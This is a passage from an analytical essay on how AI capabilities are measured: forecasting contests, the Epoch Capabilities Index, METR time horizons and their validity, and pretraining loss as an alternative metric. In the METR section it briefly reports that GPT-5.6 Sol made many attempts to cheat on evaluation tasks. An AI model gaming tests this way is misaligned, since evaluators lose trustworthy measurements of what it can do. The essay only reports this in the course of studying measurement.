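or about 340. If the second forecaster said 0.68 instead of 0.6, it would take about 8,400. Questions about the same election or the same company are not independent, which raises the number further.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* explains that the forecasting site gives major AI models the same fixed prompt and ranks them as events settle the questions. The site also holds tournaments for bots built by other developers. Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, which lets Metaculus compare AI with people. Because a bot may search for news or combine several forecasts, the tournaments compare whole systems, while the fixed prompt gives a fairer comparison of the underlying models.

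Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more.

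A 20-point gap closed within a year, which is good evidence that AI forecasting improved quickly. The tie is weaker evidence about who is now better, because the professionals answered only 99 of the questions in the spring. In the Brier example, 99 questions would be enough to separate the two forecasters only if one of them were off by about 18 percentage points on every question.

Bots have also risen in the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* records that one Metaculus bot came 37th of 551 in the summer of 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn, and that another came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring of 2026. In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won before. Luck affects any single contest, and the number of entrants varied widely, so the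 differences between these rankings don't reliably measure how much the bots improved.

ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better). By July 2026, models had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

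Measuring how far models move ahead of superforecasters will be harder, because nobody knows the best possible score. If unavoidable uncertainty accounts for 0.075 of the superforecasters' score of 0.081, a perfect forecaster would beat them by only 0.006. Improvement would then appear to slow down near that limit, whatever was happening to the models' abilities. A model may also catch up by repeating a published human forecast it has found, which is useful but does not show independent judgement.

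### Disputes settled after training

Most forecasting questions concern the next few months because evaluators want results soon, but scientific disputes often take decades to settle. Evaluators could avoid the wait by training a model only on text from before a dispute ended. For example, Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A model trained only on text from 1950 or earlier could estimate the probability that Wegener was right, and evaluators could score the forecast immediately.

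The choice of disputes could easily bias such a test. In famous disputes, the majority was often wrong, so a model that always sided with the minority would do very well. Evaluators would need to sample from all the disputes of a period before looking at who won. They would also need to keep later knowledge out of the training text, including modern introductions to old books. Because much less text survives from before 1950, the model would probably be far weaker than a frontier model. The test might show which training method produces better judgement, but it could not rank the frontier models.

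Evaluators can test frontier models on disputes that were settled after each model was trained. Before October 2026, they could have asked for the probability that the matrix multiplication exponent is 2. A model that gave this popular answer a 90% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.81, while one that gave it 40% would have scored 0.16. A single question provides little evidence, but evaluators could record forecasts for hundreds of open conjectures now and score them as Lean proofs appear. This test would still be incomplete, because the conjectures solved first may be the easier ones. As a similar safeguard for their own benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing models only on conjectures that were still open when the last model finished training.

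### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A company choosing a model for policy advice might reasonably look at its proofs and forecasts. How useful they are as evidence depends on how far the same ability helps with questions that nobody can check. This is difficult to test, because the only measure of success on those questions is somebody's opinion of the answer.

Newer models usually do better on both kinds of question, but this is weak evidence of transfer. Companies improve many abilities with each generation, so two abilities can rise together even if neither helps the other. A better test would be to give one copy of a model extra training on mathematics and compare it with an unchanged copy. The closest evidence so far is that thinking modes, which developers probably train mainly on mathematics and code, had mixed effects on Claude models' ratings of philosophical critiques.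 This is stronger evidence against automatic transfer than against any transfer at all.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division within one project. Claude Opus 4.8 did almost all the engineering for its two research papers but drew conclusions that its experiments did not support. This may be partly because developers can use a program to reward working code during training, but nobody has a program that recognises good research judgement. If so, results on checkable tasks will tend to overstate what models can do on other tasks. Epoch AI raises the same possibility within mathematics, where AI may be especially well suited to problems with verifiable solutions.

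Some questions about a verified proof remain matters of opinion, such as whether its ideas are new. GPT-6 Astra disproved one Erdős conjecture six times, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments. They call such counting subtle and subjective, and say experts may need time to tell an important new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* described even the most impressive AI results so far as applications of known techniques. Lean can't confirm or refute that description, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

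In First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 AI submissions on ten research problems without knowing which system had written which. They judged correctness, novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations. At least one submission passed on seven of the problems. If evaluators also checked the same submissions in Lean, they could see whether the systems with the most valid proofs also had the most interesting ones.

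The mathematician Daniel Litt has written that in his own work, choosing what to prove is often much harder than finding the proof. FrontierMath Erdős cannot measure that skill, because Erdős and Bloom had already chosen the questions. Forecasts have a similar limit in policy work, because two models that predict the effects of a higher minimum wage equally well may still give different recommendations on whether to raise it.

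## Evidence from scales that combine many tests

Measuring a rate of progress takes years of results, and few tests stay useful that long. FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated in 14 months, and a model from 2022 would have scored close to zero on it. Researchers therefore link many tests into one scale that covers both weak and strong models. They measure the rate of progress as the slope of a line fitted to models' scores on this scale against their release dates, usually including only models that set a record on release.

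### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives each model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The ECI treats each benchmark as one question and assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

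Suppose two models take a benchmark with a slope of 1. One scores 88%, so its C − D is 2, and the other scores 27%, so its C − D is −1. The models are therefore 3 units apart in capability. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart, because on a steeper benchmark a smaller difference in capability produces the same difference in scores.

The equation also allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. If model B is 1 unit above model A on an old benchmark, and model C is 2 units above B on a newer one, then C is 3 units above A. In practice, a computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once.

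The scale's zero and unit size are conventions, so only the differences between scores could be meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

Epoch AI's published scores show how much a rate of progress calculated from such a scale can depend on the starting point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, a rise of 17 points a year. If we measure the earlier period from GPT-3.5, which scored 118.6 in March 2022, the rate up to June 2024 was 5 points a year, so the pace then more than tripled. If we start with Megatron-Turing NLG, which scored 110.0 about seven weeks before GPT-3.5, the earlier rate was 8.4 points a year and the pace only doubled.

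A trend line fitted to many models' scores depends less on any one model. Using such a line, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. However, the oldest scores are very uncertain. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG's score runs from 93.9 to 127.2, which is wider than the gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them in hours of human work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only ten minutes to finish a task that would take a person four hours.

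To estimate the horizon, METR first works out how long a human expert needs for each task, most of which involve software. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If h is the horizon and t is the human time for a task, the curve is

P(success) = σ(α(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

If h is four hours and α is 0.6, the model has a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 48 minutes. The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, except that a task's difficulty is based on how long people take to complete it, not on how often models fail at it.

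METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, a little over a threefold rise each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a revised set of tasks that METR released in January 2026, puts the more recent rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

### Whether equal steps are equal amounts of progress

Progress looks like a fairly straight line when charted in ECI scores, but curves steeply upwards when charted as time horizons in hours. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that both charts show essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis is an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts of capability.

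The assumed curve determines the size of the steps on the ECI. The logistic curve is conventional, but others can fit benchmark scores just as well. One alternative is the cumulative form of the bell curve. The table compares the two curves on a benchmark with a slope of 1.

| Improvement in score | Logistic curve | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 88% | 2.0 units | 1.2 units |
| From 98% to 99.9% | 3.0 units | 1.0 unit |

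The rise from 98% to 99.9% is the larger improvement on the logistic curve but the smaller one on the other curve. Progress in a year when models gained the last few points of a benchmark could therefore look fast or slow depending on the curve used.

Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall shape of the ECI's history. He is more concerned that benchmark makers design their tests around current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. For example, an old benchmark might spread its questions evenly over ten units of ability, while a new one squeezes the same number of questions into two. A model family that gains one unit a year would then gain 10 points a year on the old benchmark and 50 on the new one.

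The ECI is meant to correct for this by estimating a slope for each benchmark. The correction works if the estimated slopes are right and every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which Lewis doubts. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average. The fitting procedure penalises extreme slopes, and when Lewis removed the penalty, the ratio rose to about 2. If the true slope of a new benchmark were 2 and the penalty pulled the estimate down to 1.5, a rise in score from 27% to 88% would count as 2 units instead of 1.5, making progress appear a third faster than it was.

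The data are also sparse compared with those behind human tests. Test designers can give hundreds of questions to thousands of people. The ECI covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

Someone could build a better scale by using only benchmarks with the same slope, so that one unit would multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. Lewis accepts that this would be a proper interval scale, but it would measure how well models answer benchmark questions. Ability at mathematics might still rise faster or slower than ability at answering mathematics questions.

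Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, but an example from Lewis makes it hard to treat hours as amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured amounts of capability, the 426 minutes gained in that single update would be a larger advance than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

Measured in doublings, the same update was a more plausible 1.3 steps. Lewis suggests that the time a task takes humans grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, exponential growth in the horizon would correspond to roughly steady growth in ability. He also points out that a task's length depends on who does it. METR's engineers completed some tasks taken from their own work about ten times faster than the outside experts did, so the same task could take one hour or ten depending on whom METR timed.

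Each doubling of a model's time horizon may not represent an equal gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series of models that improved steadily would appear to speed up as it crossed this range and then slow down.

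### Why the ranking holds up better

Stretching or squeezing a scale changes the distances between models but not their order. If one model scores higher than another on most benchmarks, it will have a higher capability score under any reasonable curve. Lewis accepts that a higher score is usually evidence of a better model, even when nobody can tell how much better it is.

The ranking is most reliable between generations. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI score of 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, while Gemini 3 Pro's interval starts at 151.5. Neighbouring models are much harder to rank. GPT-5.2 scored 2 points below Gemini 3 Pro, but its interval, from 149.0 to 157.0, includes Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154.0. The order of such close models may also depend on the mixture of tests, since adding several difficult coding benchmarks would favour the model that is better at code.

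Time horizons can rank models in the wrong order. Opus 4.6 failed a few of the short tasks, and changing those failures to successes in the data lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The added successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A model that matched Opus 4.6 on every long task and beat it on the short ones would therefore have a lower time horizon.

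### Whether progress sped up in 2024

If each scale has its own distortions, several scales are unlikely to bend upwards together by coincidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a bend in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. With the logarithm, steady doubling of the time horizon counts as a constant rate, and only doubling that speeds up counts as acceleration.

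The researchers fitted eight types of curve to each measure. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. They judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. For example, they fitted each curve to ECI scores up to June 2024, measured its errors over the following six months, added the next model to the data, and repeated the process. They also filled in the days between releases with a steadily rising score, to check whether frequent releases made progress look faster than it was.

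Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fitted all three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the study does not establish a precise rate of growth. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

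Lewis answers that the acceleration in all three measures may come from how the tests were put together. Many of the benchmarks added to the ECI from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which is what reasoning models do best. Only one test in the mathematics index, MATH Level 5, predates 2024, and its slope is 30–40% lower than the others. METR's set combines short tasks, many of them single software actions, with much longer ones, and the acceleration appears at about the point where the leading models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones.

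Longer tasks should separate models more sharply. If a task requires 20 correct steps, a model that succeeds at 95% of steps will complete it 36% of the time, while one that succeeds at 97% will complete it 54% of the time. A 2-point gap on single steps becomes an 18-point gap on the whole task. METR fits one slope to all of a model's results on short and long tasks, so its curve can't correct for this effect of task length.

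WeirdML fits Lewis's explanation because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope that did not change in 2024. It also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers have not focused their training on WeirdML's setting, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest bend. Lewis calls his own case far from conclusive.

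The two best-known bends differ in size, which suggests that at least one scale is uneven. Epoch AI estimates that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024 on the ECI and by 40% in October 2024 on the time horizon. If both scales rose in a straight line with the same underlying capability, they would show the same percentage acceleration at the same time, apart from random error, because a change of units multiplies the slopes before and after a bend by the same number. The random error may be large, and the figures give little support to any exact number.

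Testing old and new models on one large, fixed set of questions with similar slopes would help settle the matter. If the bend disappeared, Lewis's explanation would become much more likely. Until then, it seems reasonable to believe that reasoning models improved unusually quickly at mathematics and code, and to treat "two to three times as fast" as a description of the scale.

### A second possible bend

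Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) plots it for Anthropic's models, including some the company had not released. It examines whether progress sped up again with Claude Mythos, a line of models larger than the Opus line.

A one-time jump is easy to confuse with an acceleration when there are few models. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points every six months, and then a larger model adds a one-time gain of 8 points. The index rises 18 points in those six months, so the rate seems to have nearly doubled. Only the next release can show whether the index has returned to rising 10 points every six months or is still rising by 18.

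dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum user's redrawing of METR's plot, shows how much depends on which models go into it. The versions include only public models, only Opus models, or only the largest line at each date. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone. According to dprkay, however, a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the points quite well. Internal use of Mythos to speed up research could explain the steeper slope, but an index of test scores cannot identify the cause.

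dprkay also converts distances on the index into time. Two unreleased versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points differently from public models with the same dates, and at a trend of 29 points a year that is about three weeks of progress. The conversion is useful as a rough guide to how close the models are, but it assumes that points are worth the same amount everywhere on the scale.

Outsiders have little other evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

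### When METR's tasks ran out

A time horizon becomes unreliable when a model can do nearly all the tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Opus 4.6, which appeared soon afterwards, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought that was much too low.

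The interval is so wide because only tasks near the limit of a model's ability help locate its horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded at 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and at 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. In a logistic model with a known slope, the information from a task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%. The 82 short tasks therefore provide about as much information as six or seven tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

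METR then estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval overlaps almost entirely with that of Opus 4.6, so the two horizons alone are not enough to tell which model is better. Both models can attempt the same tasks, so counting the tasks that only one of them completed would be a more sensitive comparison, although it would not show how far ahead the better model is.

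By June, METR had largely stopped giving a number for new models in its reports. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model had completed before, though it occasionally misread detailed instructions. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how it counted the model's many attempts to cheat.

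Later tests relied on a few tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR used five, including a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a limited budget. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of strong results on that contest, along with information from Anthropic. This judgment ranks the models and roughly indicates the gap between them, but no longer places them on a common scale.

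### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence on the abilities that matter most for automating AI research, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The title also says that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes the two main additions as tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and tasks that are more open-ended.

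On tasks with a checkable result, the exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier figures reasonably well, since doubling at that rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would reach 40 hours in August, and GPT-6 Astra was setting records on other tests in September. The comparison is approximate because Opus 4.6 was measured on a different set of tasks.

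The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. According to Faisal, no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. A reader could therefore take the same results as steady improvement or as continued failure.

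The change in those grades is evidence that the models improved. It can't be converted into a rate of improvement, because nobody has established how far "clearly below" is from "borderline above", or whether the next grade is the same distance from "borderline above". The grades also depend on what METR's own staff find useful.

In another task, the models rated philosophical arguments and performed worse than humans. This task was probably similar to METR's September test of Opus 5.5, which used the rated critiques collected by Cooper and colleagues. If so, the models' ratings agreed less closely with the reference ratings than other people's did. A model could also get this result by noticing a flaw that the original raters had missed.

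Longer tasks also make it harder to measure how long humans take. Timing three experts on each of 30 one-hour tasks takes 90 hours of work. For 30 forty-hour tasks, it takes 3,600 hours, or about two working years. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the hours needed to time a new set of suitable tasks double just as quickly. Cotra notes that METR already relied more on estimated human times for its long tasks than for its short ones.

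*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, suggests that errors in human completion times affect the trend less than they affect individual horizons. The analysis allowed for the small number of people who attempted each task, for failed attempts, and for tasks nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

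The doubling time is stable because an error that changes every task's time by the same factor cancels out. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. The doubling time does change if the factor grows with task length. Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. If the people timed on the long tasks were twice as fast as those timed on the short ones, the short-task group would need 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks. Measured by that group's speed, the horizon doubled five times, at 3.2 months each. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error without more data from METR.

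### What happens to contested tasks

Most tests behind these scales have an answer key or a program that checks the result. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the outcome. It cautions that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

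Company data suggest that the difference can be large even within technical work. OpenAI reported in November that its models do less well on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original, more checkable tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that mechanically marked tests select clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. At an 80% success rate, his estimates of METR-style time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

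Those ratios are indirect because Naam obtained the METR-style horizons by converting ECI scores, so any unevenness in either scale affects them. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible or unclear, which would lower the measured horizon even if the model was not at fault. A constant ratio of 33 would not change the doubling time. Naam's more important finding is that the ratio grew between June and October, which would mean that models improved more slowly on real work than on the tests.

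Adding contested questions to the scales would not be simple, because the ECI's equation assumes that a capable enough model can approach 100%. That is false if the answer key contains errors or records a narrow majority. Suppose 18% of the recorded answers are wrong, as reviewers found in parts of Humanity's Last Exam, and two models score 55% and 74%. With a slope of 1, those scores put the models 0.85 units apart. If neither model ever matches a wrong answer, they were right on 67% and 90% of the sound questions, which puts them 1.51 units apart, so ignoring the errors would hide almost half of the distance between them.

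Epoch AI makes a correction of this kind for WeirdML, where some problems have a known ceiling below 100%. It replaces each raw score with

(raw score − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate).

The ceiling for a contested question would be the score of the best possible answers, and nobody knows that score. The expert agreement rate would be a poor substitute because a model can exceed it.

Without a correction, a contested benchmark would have little influence on the index. Disagreement among experts narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad models, so the fitted slope is low. A benchmark's weight in such a fit depends on the square of its slope, so one with half the usual slope counts about a quarter as much. If a model became far better at weighing arguments about the minimum wage but no better at anything else, its ECI score would barely change and its time horizon would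 stay the same.

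## Evidence from pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures a language model without an answer key, a judge or a checking program. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its developers then test it on text held out of the training data. The loss is the average error of its predictions on that text.

Companies rarely publish this figure for their best models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that all developers should adopt the measure. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve and several objections.

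### Scoring a prediction

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model has read "I really like" and gives "chocolate" a probability of 2%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.02, or 3.91. A probability of 100% would give a loss of zero. The average over a text of T tokens is

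L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(next token | earlier tokens).

This average is the cross-entropy, and another name for it is log-perplexity. The table applies it to two imaginary models.

| Next token | Model A: probability | Model A: loss | Model B: probability | Model B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.00 | 5% | 3.00 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 | 4% | 3.22 |
| Average | | 2.53 | | 2.30 |

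Perplexity is e^L, which is 12.6 for model A and 10 for model B. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Predicting a text well is equivalent to compressing it well. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that if a model gives a token probability p, −log₂ p is the smallest number of bits needed to store that token for someone who has the same model. A loss of 0.91 nats per token is 1.31 bits per token, so a file of a million tokens would take up about 164 kilobytes. At a loss of 0.76, the same file would take up about 137 kilobytes.

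Pachocki's argument starts from this equivalence. He thinks the many seemingly separate techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Prediction might require intelligence. Grammar is enough to predict that a verb will follow "the dog", but to predict the number a program prints, a model has to work out what the program does.

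### Why the test needs no expert

If an answer key contains a mistake, a model loses a mark for answering that question correctly. Held-out text contains mistakes too, but the model's task is to predict what the writer wrote, mistakes included. Experts who disagree about the subject can still agree on which token comes next in the text.

Like the Brier score for forecasts, cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities earn the best expected score. If the true chance of each possible token is t and the model's probability for it is q, the expected loss is

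−Σ t ln t + Σ t ln(t/q).

The second sum is zero only when q equals t for every token. The first sum is uncertainty that no model can remove. If a text records the tosses of a fair coin, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per toss.

The test also produces more data than a benchmark like GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. A million tokens supply a million scored predictions, though neighbouring ones are related. The same test works for weak and strong models, so nobody has to link old benchmarks to new ones.

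### OpenAI's results

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, describes the data as the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Private code is a sensible choice because it is less likely than public text to be in the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each value L into e^−L, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

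| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki also thinks that a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining itself is conceivable as soon as 2027.

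He linked mathematical discovery to a loss of 0.76 after it had happened. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.68–0.70 comes in advance, but "transformative" is too vague for anyone to judge the forecast right or wrong. A list of specific tasks that no model can do yet would better test whether loss predicts ability.

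Pachocki's stated purpose is to track the pace of progress and give developers a basis for shared safety standards. A measure that needs no judge is also appealing for comparing models on questions where judges disagree, but it has to meet different requirements for that use.

### The steep fall in 2026

Cotra and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

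The ratio of seven depends heavily on the slow early period. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, but Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The earlier rate of 0.022 therefore averages one large drop with a long period of little change. If the data had begun with GPT-4, that rate would have been closer to zero and the ratio could have been far higher, even though the 2026 data would be the same.

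The near-standstill also suggests an ordinary explanation for the bend. gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with a large stock of computing power available. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, in similar terms. gw doesn't insist that this account is true, but considers it the null hypothesis and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

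OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, an average of about 0.04 a year. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon return to falling at roughly that rate. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would then take about a year and a half, compared with less than five months at the rate since February. Continued rapid progress would favour other explanations, such as AI systems speeding up the research, although a further increase in computing power could have the same effect.

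Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. He also reports a concern about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's losses on a text add up to 900, an average of 0.90 over 1,000 tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 950 tokens, the average rises to about 0.95, even though the predictions are just as good overall. Without a correction, such a change would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later acceleration look larger. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters avoids this problem.

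Newer models also have an advantage on recent text. If the held-out code uses a software library from 2025, a model trained in 2022 will predict it badly, however capable it is. Measuring the same 13 models' loss on older code and on non-code text would show how much this matters. Raschka would like the losses plotted against the computing power used in training instead of the date. That graph could show whether OpenAI had found better methods or mainly trained larger models.

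### Models with similar loss and different abilities

Kaplan grants that loss is "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the next stage, where models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives the loss of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability.

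| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost equal losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

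GPT-4.5 is a more serious case, because ranking by loss gives the wrong order. Its loss is 0.026 below o3's, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at OpenAI's earlier rate, but it scored 12 points lower on the index. Someone choosing a model by its pretraining loss would have picked GPT-4.5 over both o1 and o3.

The 22 points may overstate o3's general improvement, because such indices favour the mathematics and coding skills that reinforcement learning improves most easily. But a user who wants mathematics or code from a model needs to know about gains in those skills, and pretraining loss can't show them.

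Reasoning at length doesn't lower the measured loss either, as Pachocki acknowledges. The test measures the probability the model assigns to each next token before it can work on the problem, so the loss can understate what the model could do with time to reason.

This may be why loss and capability indices depart from their trends at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly moving. In 2026, loss broke sharply from its trend, but two capability indices, including Epoch AI's, did not.

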